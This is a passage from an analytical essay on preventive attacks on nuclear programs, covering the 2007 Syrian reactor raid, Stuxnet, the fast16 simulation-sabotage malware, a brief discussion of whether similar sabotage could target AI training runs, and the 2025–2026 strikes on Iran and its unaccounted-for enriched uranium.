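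The two governments had much the same evidence but different standards of proof. Israel saw a secret plutonium reactor in a hostile neighboring country as a threat to its existence, whatever else Syria had built. Bush also wanted evidence of what Syria would do with the plutonium. Syria would not have needed a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium until the reactor had run for some time, so a government that waited for one might have had to bomb a radioactive reactor. Bush's plan aimed to avoid this by stopping the reactor before startup, but it relied on Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, giving way in public. Assad later spent years denying that Syria had built a reactor and obstructing inspectors, which suggests that he would have done the same in 2007, though he might have behaved differently while the reactor was still standing and the United States was threatening it. Exposing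 the reactor would also have made a later raid much harder to keep quiet.

### A raid that nobody admitted

Israel kept silent after the raid. Until October, its censors stopped local journalists from reporting even that Israeli aircraft had attacked a military target in Syria, according to Fox News' *Satellite Images Show Syrian Facility Resembling N. Korean Nuke Reactor*. Syria protested quietly about the violation of its airspace and otherwise said little. The Washington Times (2008) reported that the Bush administration briefed 22 members of Congress but withheld its intelligence from the public for seven months to avoid provoking Syrian military retaliation. Officials feared that confirming the story would put Assad under great pressure to strike back.

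A leader whose country has been publicly humiliated may have to retaliate to protect his standing at home and abroad. If the attacker does not boast, the leader can pretend that little happened. Assad had a further reason to keep quiet, because demanding revenge for the reactor would have meant admitting that he had been building one in violation of Syria's agreement with the IAEA.

Assad maintained that Israel had hit an unused military building. In an interview that the Associated Press (2008) reported, he asked whether it was "logical for a nuclear site to be left without protection" by anti-aircraft guns, and in the open where satellites could see it. Guns would have drawn attention to the building, so their absence was probably part of the disguise, though it also made the building easier to bomb.

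Syria did not retaliate even after the target became publicly known. By October 2007 newspapers were reporting that it was a reactor, and the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, had published satellite images of the site. The United States confirmed the story the following April. Perhaps deniability mattered most in the first few weeks, or perhaps Israel's military superiority would have deterred Assad anyway. By the summer of 2008, Syria and Israel were also holding indirect talks through Turkey. On 1 August, Israeli commandos shot Suleiman dead at a resort on the Syrian coast. According to an American cable quoted by Al Majalla, some Syrian leaders wanted to end the talks if Israel had killed him, while others wanted to continue.

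Israel did not officially acknowledge the raid until 21 March 2018, according to a 2025 IAEA report. This was more than ten years later, when Syria was in a civil war. Israel could not have stayed silent about its 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, because that reactor was public knowledge.

### What the inspectors found

To maintain its story, Syria had to get rid of the evidence. Crews removed equipment at night or under tarpaulins, and on 10 October 2007 they blew up what was left of the building. The explosion at first helped American analysts, because it exposed heavily reinforced concrete around the reactor vessel and heat exchangers, in the same layout as in the photographs. By the end of the month the crews had covered the debris with earth, and they later put up another building on top of it.

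Assad let IAEA inspectors visit the site once in the years after the raid, in June 2008. They found particles of chemically processed natural uranium, which Syria said came from Israel's bombs, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*. The IAEA replied that their composition did not fit that explanation. In a 2010 report, the IAEA also noted that Syria had tried to buy pumping equipment and large quantities of graphite and barite, a dense mineral used in radiation shielding. Syria said all of these were for civilian use. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared, in wording quoted by Dawn. The next month its board found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council.

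The investigation then made little progress until 2024, when Assad's government let inspectors take samples at three other sites the IAEA had linked to the reactor. They found more particles of processed natural uranium at one of them. Rebels overthrew Assad that December, and the new government promised full access in June 2025. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the government told the agency on 17 July 2026 that it had found another site. Inspectors had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material hidden there, according to *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (ABC News, 2026).

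They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods. *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026) adds that Syria had made its own fuel for the reactor. When a reporter asked in 2008 where Syria would have obtained its uranium, the American officials had no answer they could share. Excavation at the bombed site uncovered a cooling system consistent with a reactor. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that the reactor "was almost completed" (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*). This contradicts the first press accounts, from October 2007, which had said that completion was years away. But the agency has not established when Syria made the fuel rods, so it is unclear how soon the reactor could have started.

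The IAEA also linked one of the three other sites to "planned reprocessing activities", according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). This supports what American intelligence believed in 2007 but had too little evidence to state with confidence. Still, these plans fall short of a finished weapons program. Inspectors have found no working reprocessing plant, and there is no public evidence that Syria ever separated any plutonium, as Népszava's *Hetvenhárom tonna urán került elő Szíriában, lezárták az Aszad-korszak atomügyét* (2026) points out.

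On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board declared by consensus that Syria was no longer in breach, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*. The uranium is under IAEA surveillance. The full extent of North Korea's help and the reprocessing plans is still unknown.

### Why people count it as a success

Iraq secretly built a larger program after Israel bombed Osirak, but Syria does not seem to have done the same. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the Syrian program after 2007 as mostly destroyed, with the remaining research and storage sites mostly inactive. The civil war would have made rebuilding difficult, but it began only in 2011, and nobody has found evidence that Syria started a second reactor in the three and a half years before that. Without the raid, the Islamic State group might have captured a completed reactor containing radioactive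 fuel when it took most of Deir ez-Zor province in 2014, a danger the raid's planners could not have foreseen.

All this followed from destroying one building. The raid left Syria with its uranium and any fuel plant it already had. Yadlin said Israel had concentrated on the reactor because any uranium in Syria would lose its value without the reactor. The uranium found in 2026 supports his view, since Syria had no other reactor or enrichment plant that could have turned it into bomb material. By contrast, the fuel that survived at Osirak was already weapons-grade.

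The reactor was also the only part of the program that Syria could not replace by itself. The American officials said only North Korea had built reactors of this type in the previous 35 years, and that it had helped Syria for cash. A North Korean delegation visited soon after the raid, and the Americans believed North Korean advisers had helped assess the damage. But a new reactor would have required another large purchase and years of construction while foreign intelligence agencies were watching for one.

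| Test | Result in Syria |
|---|---|
| Location | Passed late: analysts had found the building by 2006 but identified it only in 2007 |
| Timing | Passed with an unknown margin: the reactor had no fuel, but visible work had ended a month earlier |
| Bottleneck | Passed: Syria had one reactor and depended on North Korea for it |
| Reconstitution | Passed: no known attempt to rebuild, although the uranium survived |
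| Response | Passed: no military retaliation, but years of obstructing inspectors |

Soon after Assad fell, Israel bombed the entrances to a storage site to keep anyone from reaching the surviving uranium inside. Axios reports that Israel later threatened to bomb the site again if the uranium stayed there or if Syria tried to retrieve it. In the summer of 2026, Israeli observers saw movement nearby and suspected that the new government was trying to retrieve the uranium, perhaps with Turkish help. The United States asked Israel not to act and brought in the IAEA. American officials then said they hoped to have the uranium removed by the end of the year, but Syria has since said the uranium will stay in the country.

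## Stuxnet and sabotage by software

In the autumn of 2007, around the time Israel bombed Syria's reactor, a Dutch mole installed malware on computers in Iran. The malware, later known as Stuxnet, damaged the centrifuges that Iran was using to enrich uranium at Natanz. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, an article by the journalist Kim Zetter, describes Stuxnet as the work of the United States and Israel. Preparations were under way by November 2005, and President Bush approved the operation after a successful test in the United States in early 2006. The operation aimed to slow Iran down long enough to bring it back to negotiations.

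Syria had depended on one reactor, but Natanz had thousands of identical centrifuges in underground halls. A Carnegie Endowment chapter on cyber conflict classifies both Stuxnet and the Osirak raid as preventive force, but unlike the raid, Stuxnet operated for years and depended on Iran not noticing it.

### How Stuxnet broke centrifuges

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) is the most detailed account of the attack. Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, compared the malware's code with photographs and film from inside the plant. Iran's IR-1 centrifuge was an old European design that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen and passed on. Iran never got it to run reliably, but could build new centrifuges faster than the old ones broke.

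Iran grouped the centrifuges into cascades of 164, each arranged in 15 stages. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from the others so that engineers could replace it while the rest kept running. If several failed in the same stage, the gas pressure there rose. This could damage the remaining centrifuges, so Iran gave every stage an exhaust valve to release the excess gas. Without this protection system, Iran could not have kept such fragile machines enriching for long.

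The first version of Stuxnet took over the controllers that ran the protection system. Most of the time it let them work normally. When it attacked, it recorded 21 seconds of ordinary sensor readings and played them back in a loop, so the operators' screens and alarms showed nothing wrong. It then closed valves so that gas kept flowing into the cascade but could not get out. The malware monitored the centrifuges and ended the attack before they failed in large numbers. Langner thinks it was meant to strain the rotors, the spinning cylinders inside the centrifuges, so that they would wear out early.

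In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler version that changed the speed of the rotors. An IR-1 centrifuge normally turns about 63,000 times a minute. Stuxnet set the target to 84,600 for fifteen minutes, and about a month later it spent fifty minutes slowing the rotors almost to a stop and bringing them back up to speed. The higher speed put more stress on the rotor walls. Slowing down and speeding up took the rotors through speeds at which they vibrate and can break.

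Langner found that only the first version replayed recorded readings, although many accounts say the second did too. The second version suspended the plant's own control program, which normally updated the speeds in the controller's memory. Any screen that read the speeds from that memory would have kept showing the last normal one. Operators might still have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection.

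The attackers had reasons not to destroy every centrifuge. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 and had another 5,000 in stock. Langner estimates that destroying all the working ones at once would have delayed Iran by no more than two years, and that Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. Pakistan lost 4,000 centrifuges to an earthquake in 1981 and still built a bomb. Unexplained failures, by contrast, might go on for years and make the engineers doubt their own competence.

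This approach required very good intelligence. Langner argues that the attackers must have tested the malware on a working cascade filled with real uranium gas. They also had to know the plant's layout in detail. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in a cascade, which would have made the pressure attack useless.

The first version of Stuxnet needed someone to bring an infected file or computer to the plant. The second could copy itself across local networks and USB sticks. Contractors who worked at Natanz carried it to their other clients, and it eventually reached about 100,000 computers around the world. A small Belarusian antivirus company found it in 2010. By then its developers could not have stopped it, because they had built in no way to disable it on an infected controller.

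### How much damage it did

The best-known estimate of Stuxnet's damage, about 1,000 centrifuges, comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), which drew on the quarterly reports of IAEA inspectors. Between June and November 2009, the number of cascades enriching uranium in one section of the plant fell from twelve to six. The plant had 8,692 centrifuges installed that November, the most up to then, but by the following February Iran had disconnected 11 of the section's 18 cascades. Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, which implied that they had broken.

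Linking the breakage to Stuxnet required more evidence. The security firm Symantec had decoded much of the speed attack in its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010). After slowing a motor down, the malware returned it to 1,064 cycles per second. An official had given Albright's institute exactly the same figure in 2008 as the IR-1's normal frequency. The highest speed the malware ordered was close to the speed at which the rotor would fly apart. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, also admitted that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number" of centrifuges.

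But Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the type of motor equipment the malware targeted. Poor manufacturing could also have caused the failures. Officials close to the IAEA said that up to a tenth of the centrifuges, or about 870 of 8,692, could break in an ordinary year. At that rate, the damage attributed to Stuxnet was slightly more than a normal year's breakage, but it happened within a few months.

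The plant's output of low-enriched uranium rose during those months. Albright and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out an effect, since Iran may have replaced broken machines quickly and might have produced even more without the attack. For months afterwards, the plant also used more uranium gas for each kilogram of product, a sign that the centrifuges were working inefficiently.

Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, used IAEA data to argue that the evidence of damage from Stuxnet was circumstantial, that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed, and that it may even have benefited Iran. Part of the argument, according to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), was that the worm exposed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Iran also had more centrifuges and was enriching uranium to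 higher levels after the worm's discovery than before. Its stock of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold, from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute, an American think tank.

This growth shows that Stuxnet did not stop the program. It is much weaker evidence about whether Stuxnet slowed the program, because Iran was already adding centrifuges before the damage and would presumably have continued. The claim that Iran benefited overall is even harder to test, because nobody knows how many centrifuges it would have built if it had never discovered the worm.

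Lindsay (2013), in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, combined the inspection reports with technical studies of the malware and press investigations. Lindsay was replying to people who thought cyberattacks would let weak states threaten strong ones cheaply. He concluded that Stuxnet at best slowed enrichment for a while, and that building such a weapon was complex enough to favor already powerful states.

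In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton (2017) estimated that Stuxnet caused a delay of less than three months. Intelligence was the main expense, because much of what the attackers needed to know about the plant was not stored on any computer. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, Slayton (2017) put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars for the attackers and tens of millions for Iran. These cost estimates are good only to the nearest power of ten.

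| Study | Main evidence | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Albright and colleagues (2010) | IAEA reports and speeds found in the code | About 1,000 centrifuges replaced, possibly because of Stuxnet |
| Langner (2013) | The code and the design of the plant | A delay of about two years |
| Barzashka (2013) | IAEA data | Little effect, perhaps a net benefit to Iran |
| Lindsay (2013) | IAEA reports, technical studies and the press | At best a temporary slowdown |
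| Slayton (2017) | Analysis of costs and benefits | A delay of under three months |

None of these authors thinks that Stuxnet crippled the program, and the longest estimate of the delay is about two years. Lindsay, Slayton and Langner also stress how much knowledge the operation required. Their agreement about the damage is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of what anyone outside Iran knows about it comes from the same IAEA inspections. The quarterly counts also cannot reveal a centrifuge that broke and was back in service before the next report.

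A poor return compared with Iran's costs does not make the operation a bad bargain. Slayton estimates that both sides valued Iran's program at around $10 billion a year. On that crude measure, three months of delay would be worth up to $2.5 billion, several times what the attackers probably spent. The United States also wanted to head off an Israeli air raid on Natanz, so part of the benefit may have been diplomatic. (Both countries eventually bombed the plant, in 2025.)

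Of the five tests, Stuxnet did best on location and timing. The IAEA had been inspecting Iran's newly exposed nuclear sites since 2003, and the attackers did not have to strike before the plant started up, since they could damage it while it was running. Stuxnet did badly on the next two tests, because Iran's program had no irreplaceable bottleneck and Iran had more centrifuges in storage than in use. Iran's response came more slowly than a missile attack would have, but it lasted longer. Slayton judges that Stuxnet probably strengthened Iran's determination to enrich uranium and led it to build up its own cyber forces.

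### fast16

Fast16, a piece of malware from the same years as Stuxnet, falsified the results of calculations rather than damaging machines. The first public trace of it appeared in 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of the tools contained a list of malware with instructions for the agency's operators, including an instruction to leave fast16 alone: "Nothing to see here – carry on". That October, someone uploaded a copy of fast16 to a website that scans suspicious files. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne found it there in 2019, but he and Vitaly Kamluk worked out what it did only years later, with the help of AI.

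SentinelOne's *fast16*, published in April 2026, describes malware from 2005 that altered high-precision calculation software while it was running, so that the software gave wrong answers. The malware also spread to other computers in the same facility, so an engineer who doubted a result and repeated the calculation on another machine would get the same wrong result.

SentinelOne had not identified the software under attack but proposed three candidates, which SecurityWeek lists as LS-DYNA, PKPM and MOHID. LS-DYNA simulates crashes and explosions, and Iran had used it in explosives research. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) found that a version of LS-DYNA from around 2005 seemed to fit, but offered no solid evidence. The article also noted an unexplained number, 19.0, in the malware's settings. It may have been a density, since uranium metal weighs about 19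 grams per cubic centimeter.

In May, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed LS-DYNA and a similar program, AUTODYN, as targets. The malware became active only in simulations of high explosives in which a material was compressed to a density that, according to Symantec, uranium reaches only inside an imploding bomb. It then lowered the pressures the program calculated. It did not alter simulations of car crashes or other ordinary uses. The copy Symantec studied could tamper with as many as ten versions of the two programs.

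The code shows what fast16 was built to do. Who wrote it, who its victims were and what effect it had are all inferences, some much stronger than others.

The NSA's instruction to leave fast16 alone makes it reasonable to guess that its developers worked for the United States or an ally. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, considers it probably American, while Zero Day also allows for Israel or another ally. The evidence for Iran as the target is the date, the focus on uranium and Iranian researchers' use of both programs. David Albright, the physicist whose institute studied the Natanz centrifuges, could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria but thinks the evidence points to Iran. However, American intelligence later concluded that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003. Albright believes that the work continued on a small scale, mostly on computers. If he is right, the simulations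 mattered more than usual, because the engineers had no explosive tests to compare them with.

The malware's effect is the least certain part of the story. Albright and Symantec's researchers think that engineers saw pressures too low to set off a chain reaction, concluded that their design had failed, and wasted months trying to fix it. Reversemode had guessed instead that engineers would overestimate a material's strength and build something that later broke. Symantec's report, however, leaves open whether the false results showed failure, false success or mere oddities. According to the report, an expert might have noticed inconsistencies, because the malware changed some values but not related ones.

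There is one hint that the victims noticed something. Fast16's developers seem to have added support for an older version of the software after covering a newer one. Perhaps the engineers blamed the newer version for their strange results and went back to the older one, so the attackers targeted that too. But nobody has published an account from inside the target program, and there are no figures like the IAEA's centrifuge counts from which to estimate a delay.

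### Could the same thing happen to a training run?

SentinelOne described fast16 as a forerunner of sabotage against very expensive computing work of national importance, such as advanced physics, cryptography and nuclear research. Training a large AI model would fit that description. No engineer can check a model's weights by reading them. A rival that corrupted the training calculation would not need to bomb anything. Some writers on AI strategy want states to threaten such sabotage openly as a deterrent.

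A training run is a harder target than a weapons simulation in one important way, because its operators expect the calculation to go wrong. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of a training run that used up to 16,384 chips. The run stopped 466 times, and 419 of those interruptions were unplanned, or about one every three hours. Faulty hardware caused most of the unplanned ones. Automatic systems handled almost all of the interruptions, and engineers had to do substantial work by hand only three times. The chips still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

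Google's *Gemini 2.5* report (2025) describes larger runs in which hardware failed several times an hour. The software continued training on the remaining chips and usually lost less than a minute. Google also dealt with silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong answer without any sign of a fault. This problem is closer to what fast16 caused. Whenever a training step produced suspicious figures, the system repeated it and compared the results. It repeated about one step in 400, and about 6% of those repeats revealed real corruption, which is roughly one step in 6,700 overall.

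Training also tolerates calculation errors fairly well. Developers deliberately round the numbers to save time, and later adjustments make up for many small errors. Larger errors tend to show in the model's predictions, which developers test throughout the run. They can also test a saved copy of the model on another computer, whereas Iran's weapons engineers, if Albright is right, had only the simulation.

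None of these defenses was designed mainly to stop a clever enemy, and what happened at Natanz is a reason not to trust them too much. Iran had also built its plant to cope with constant failures. Centrifuges that were out of service appeared as gray dots on the operators' screens, and the dots were so common that they are visible in official photographs from 2008. Because breakage was normal, the engineers had little reason to suspect an attack when more centrifuges broke. A developer that loses chips every day might also mistake sabotage for routine failure.

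Even so, checkpoints limit how much a successful saboteur could destroy. Suppose a 90-day run starts being corrupted on day 40 and engineers notice on day 60. If they kept a checkpoint from day 40, they lose 20 days of work, plus the time it takes to find the cause. If the corruption began on the first day, they lose all 60. In the worst case, they never find the cause and the next attempt fails too. Fast16 seems to have been designed for this outcome, since it made every computer in a facility give the same wrong answer. Such sabotage could delay a developer by months, but the attackers would have to stay hidden inside its systems the whole time and keep up with every change of hardware and software. The attackers behind fast16 seem to have managed this with two commercial programs, but a leading AI developer writes much of its own training software and changes it often.

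An attacker might try to stay hidden by doing only slight damage. The developer might then end up with a somewhat worse model and never know that it should have been better, but the developer could still release that model.

Sabotage of this kind also works only on a process that is still running. Stuxnet broke centrifuges but did not affect the uranium they had already enriched, and sabotaging a developer's training systems would likewise not affect the weights from a finished run. A saboteur who reached one copy of the weights could damage or delete it, but the developer could restore it from another copy, and could detect even a tiny alteration by comparing the files' digital fingerprints. After a public release, no saboteur could reach every copy.

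Stuxnet's developers lost contact with the malware in August 2010, when Iran's telecommunications provider blocked their control servers, but the copies already on infected machines kept working. Langner points out that anyone who obtained a copy could study its methods and reuse them.

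## The strikes on Iran since 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, military commanders and missile launchers. The United States joined on 22 June, and the attacks ended two days later. They destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running in Iran, two of them at Natanz, where Stuxnet had broken centrifuges about fifteen years earlier. But inspectors have not seen Iran's highly enriched uranium since the bombing began, and a second, longer war in 2026 did not reveal where it was.

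### The 12-day campaign

According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing started. No other non-nuclear member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has enriched uranium to that level. One bomb takes roughly 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. Iran's stock contained enough uranium-235 for almost twelve bombs, but further enrichment always leaves some behind, so the usual estimate is ten.

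American and Israeli intelligence agencies agreed that Iran could make bomb material quickly but disagreed about how soon it could have a weapon. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, reports that the Americans expected Iran to need one or two weeks to make the material and at least three more months to build a weapon it could deliver. Mossad thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days. Davenport's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025) notes that neither government presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a weapon. Rafael Grossi of the IAEA said his agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. The campaign was therefore preventive, although Iran was much closer to a bomb than Iraq had been in 1981 or Syria in 2007.

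In its first strikes, Israel attacked Natanz and killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists. In the following days it damaged several buildings at Isfahan, where Iran converted uranium, and an unfinished reactor near Arak. Israel had no bomb that could reach Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. The United States had one, the 30,000-pound Massive Ordnance Penetrator, and on 22 June used it in combat for the first time.

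The American attack on Isfahan was more limited. Iran stored highly enriched uranium there in tunnels even deeper than Fordow, and American planners doubted that the big bomb would get through. The United States instead fired Tomahawk cruise missiles, which hit the tunnel entrances.

Iran fired missiles at Israel within hours of the first attack, and some got past Israel's defenses. Iran responded to the American strikes by firing missiles at Al-Udeid, a US air base in Qatar, but warned the United States beforehand. President Trump then announced a ceasefire.

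### Months or years

Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's program. Over the next ten days, officials' estimates of how long the strikes had delayed it ranged from a few months to many years.

| Who | When | Estimate | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), in a leaked report | 24 June | Program set back by less than six months | Early damage assessment by US Central Command |
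| John Ratcliffe, CIA director | 25 June | Years to rebuild key sites | "New intelligence", which the CIA did not publish |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June | Weapon delayed by "many years" | Combined effect of Israeli and American strikes |
| Rafael Grossi, IAEA | 27 June | Some enrichment possible within months | Iran's surviving industry and expertise |
| Pentagon | 2 July | One to two years | None |

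These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they are estimates of different things. Ratcliffe spoke of rebuilding the sites, according to Euronews (2025). Grossi spoke of how soon Iran could run "a few cascades", in an interview reported by Michigan Public (2025). That would need much less than a rebuilt Natanz. The Israeli commission said the achievement could last indefinitely, but with a large condition, "if Iran does not get access to nuclear material", according to The Washington Times (2025).

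The DIA's report was the least certain of them. It drew on Central Command's first look at the damage, according to the Washington Examiner's *US strikes only set Iranian nuclear program back by months, intelligence suggests*. Good Morning America reported that, according to the DIA's report, gathering the necessary data would take days to weeks and other agencies had not contributed. An official told CNN that Iran's centrifuges were largely intact. Grossi thought this was extremely unlikely because centrifuges are delicate and the explosions had been enormous.

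Different sources of information may also have contributed. CSIS suggests that the Israelis relied more on agents on the ground and the Americans on satellite images and seismic data. The Israelis also seem to have assumed that Iran would abandon the bombed plants and start again elsewhere, while the Americans expected it to repair them.

CSIS then made two rough estimates of how long Iran would need to produce the material for one bomb, both assuming that it had thousands of centrifuges in storage. The estimates depended more on whether Iran could still reach its few hundred kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% than on most of the visible damage. If it could, Iran would need about six weeks to install nine cascades and another five to ten days to enrich enough for a bomb. Allowing for uncertainty, CSIS put the total at one to three months. If the uranium was destroyed or out of reach, Iran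 would have to start from uranium enriched to 5% or less and build 15 to 20 cascades, which would take at least 6 to 12 months.

US intelligence agencies later settled on an estimate of the total time Iran would need to make a nuclear weapon, including building the weapon itself. Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, a Reuters report from the spring of 2026, says the estimate was three to six months before the campaign and nine months to a year after it. The strikes therefore added about six months. The DIA's first estimate, which Trump rejected, was close to this, though it was probably wrong about the centrifuges.

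### The missing uranium

Before the war, Iran threatened to move its uranium if attacked. On 13 June its foreign minister told Grossi that Iran was taking "special measures" to protect nuclear material, and Grossi understood this to mean that Iran had moved it.

Satellites had photographed some of the preparations. Balluffier (2026), in *Satellite Image Shows Mysterious Cargo at Iranian Nuclear Site in 2025*, describes a flatbed truck carrying 18 large sealed barrels at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels on 9 June, four days before the first attack. Some analysts thought the barrels held highly enriched uranium, while others suspected a deception. According to The War Zone's *Iran's Fordow Nuclear Site Likely Sealed Up Before B-2 Strikes*, 16 cargo trucks lined the road to the tunnel at Fordow on 19 June, and bulldozers were near the entrance the next day. The trucks could have been carrying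 uranium away, but the arms control analysts David Albright and Jeffrey Lewis thought the trucks were there to seal the tunnels. They told NPR that the strikes might have missed the uranium.

Israeli officials believed that Iran had not moved the uranium and that it lay buried at Isfahan and Fordow. Vice President JD Vance at first suggested that Iran had moved it, but other American officials said later that week that it had not. The IAEA believes that about half was in the Isfahan tunnels. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) lists three other possible places: Fordow, a tunnel dug at Natanz in 2007, and Pickaxe Mountain, a deep tunnel complex nearby.

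A few trucks could carry Iran's entire stock of uranium enriched to 60%, even in its containers. Iran kept it as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges use, and in that form it weighs about 650 kilograms without the containers.

Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued that the uranium's whereabouts hardly mattered, because a bomb core is made of metal and the strikes had destroyed the plant at Isfahan that could turn uranium gas into metal. Losing the plant is a real obstacle, but a core needs only about 25 kilograms, so a much smaller workshop might do. It was also unclear how many centrifuges Iran had left, because it had kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021. OPB reported that Albright thought the American attack was meant to destroy centrifuges and infrastructure, which left the uranium as a separate problem.

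### The war of 2026

American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi advising on inspections. They planned technical talks in Vienna for the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

US officials disagreed about the case for a new preventive strike. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, wrote to the Senate in March that the 2025 strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment program and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it, according to Hall and Schneid (2026). At the hearing, she instead said that Iran had been "trying to recover from the severe damage", Al-Monitor (2026) reported. Under questioning, she stood by her written statement but added that Iran still intended to rebuild. Ratcliffe said at the same hearing that Iran was continuing its nuclear development, according to Jewish Insider (2026).

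The new war damaged the nuclear program much less than the first. American aircraft concentrated on Iran's leadership, conventional forces and arms industry, while Israel hit several nuclear targets. The attacks damaged entrance buildings at Natanz and severely damaged a plant that made heavy water, which some reactors use. They hit a plant that processed uranium ore and, for the second time, a centrifuge factory at Karaj. They also damaged a structure about 350 meters from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station.

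After two months of war, the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a nuclear weapon was still nine months to a year. Ynet's sources said the choice of targets was one reason the estimate had not changed. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, said that as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably in places too deep for American bombs to reach. US officials considered sending soldiers into the Isfahan tunnels to fetch it.

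The estimate may understate the damage. Rubio argued that Iran, having lost much of its air defense, could no longer protect its nuclear sites if it rushed to build a bomb. Albright said that knowledge can't be bombed but that know-how "certainly can be destroyed," and he thought that the killing of scientists had made an Iranian bomb less certain to work.

Iran's response also did far more damage than in 2025. It attacked data centers in the Gulf, among other targets, and cut off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. The two sides agreed to a truce on 7 April but have not made peace.

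The uranium then became one of the main subjects of the negotiations. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) describes a June memorandum that called on Iran to at least dilute it. By July the US was insisting that Iran hand it over, and said that more than 900 pounds lay under the rubble of the bombed sites, according to i24NEWS's *US says no Iran deal without enriched uranium handover* (2026). RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) quotes a November interview in which Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's national security council, said that Iran "will not remove a single atom". Ten days later the talks had stalled over the stockpile, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026).

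### A plant that inspectors never saw

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency that it had a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors asked to see it immediately, Iran agreed, and the inspectors planned to go on 13 June. The agency canceled the visit when the bombing began that day.

Seventeen months later, inspectors still had not visited the enrichment plant. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material. The agency was "increasingly concerned" that Iran would neither admit inspectors nor show them the design, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels. Iran has said only that the plant was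 subjected to military attacks. In February the agency had offered to review the design in an office in Tehran instead of at the plant, but no such review took place.

Before the war, inspectors had verified 432.9 of the estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the agency aims to check such material often enough to notice within a month if a bomb's worth goes missing. It has now not checked any of Iran's stock for almost eighteen months. In early February 2026, it saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels in commercial satellite images and asked to inspect the uranium stored there, but Iran refused.

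Each side blames the other for the end of inspections. The IAEA stopped its work when the bombing began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025 for their safety. In July Iran suspended cooperation by law. It agreed to new inspection procedures in September, then canceled them in November, on the day the IAEA's board demanded a full account of the uranium. Inspectors did return to nearly all the undamaged sites, but the second war interrupted their visits, and in the latest quarter they visited only Bushehr. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect, according to Iranian state television (PressTV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle remained and accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West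 presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The attackers caused the first interruption and Iran has chosen to prolong it, though a government that expects more bombing has an obvious reason to keep the location of its uranium secret.

### Was it a setback?

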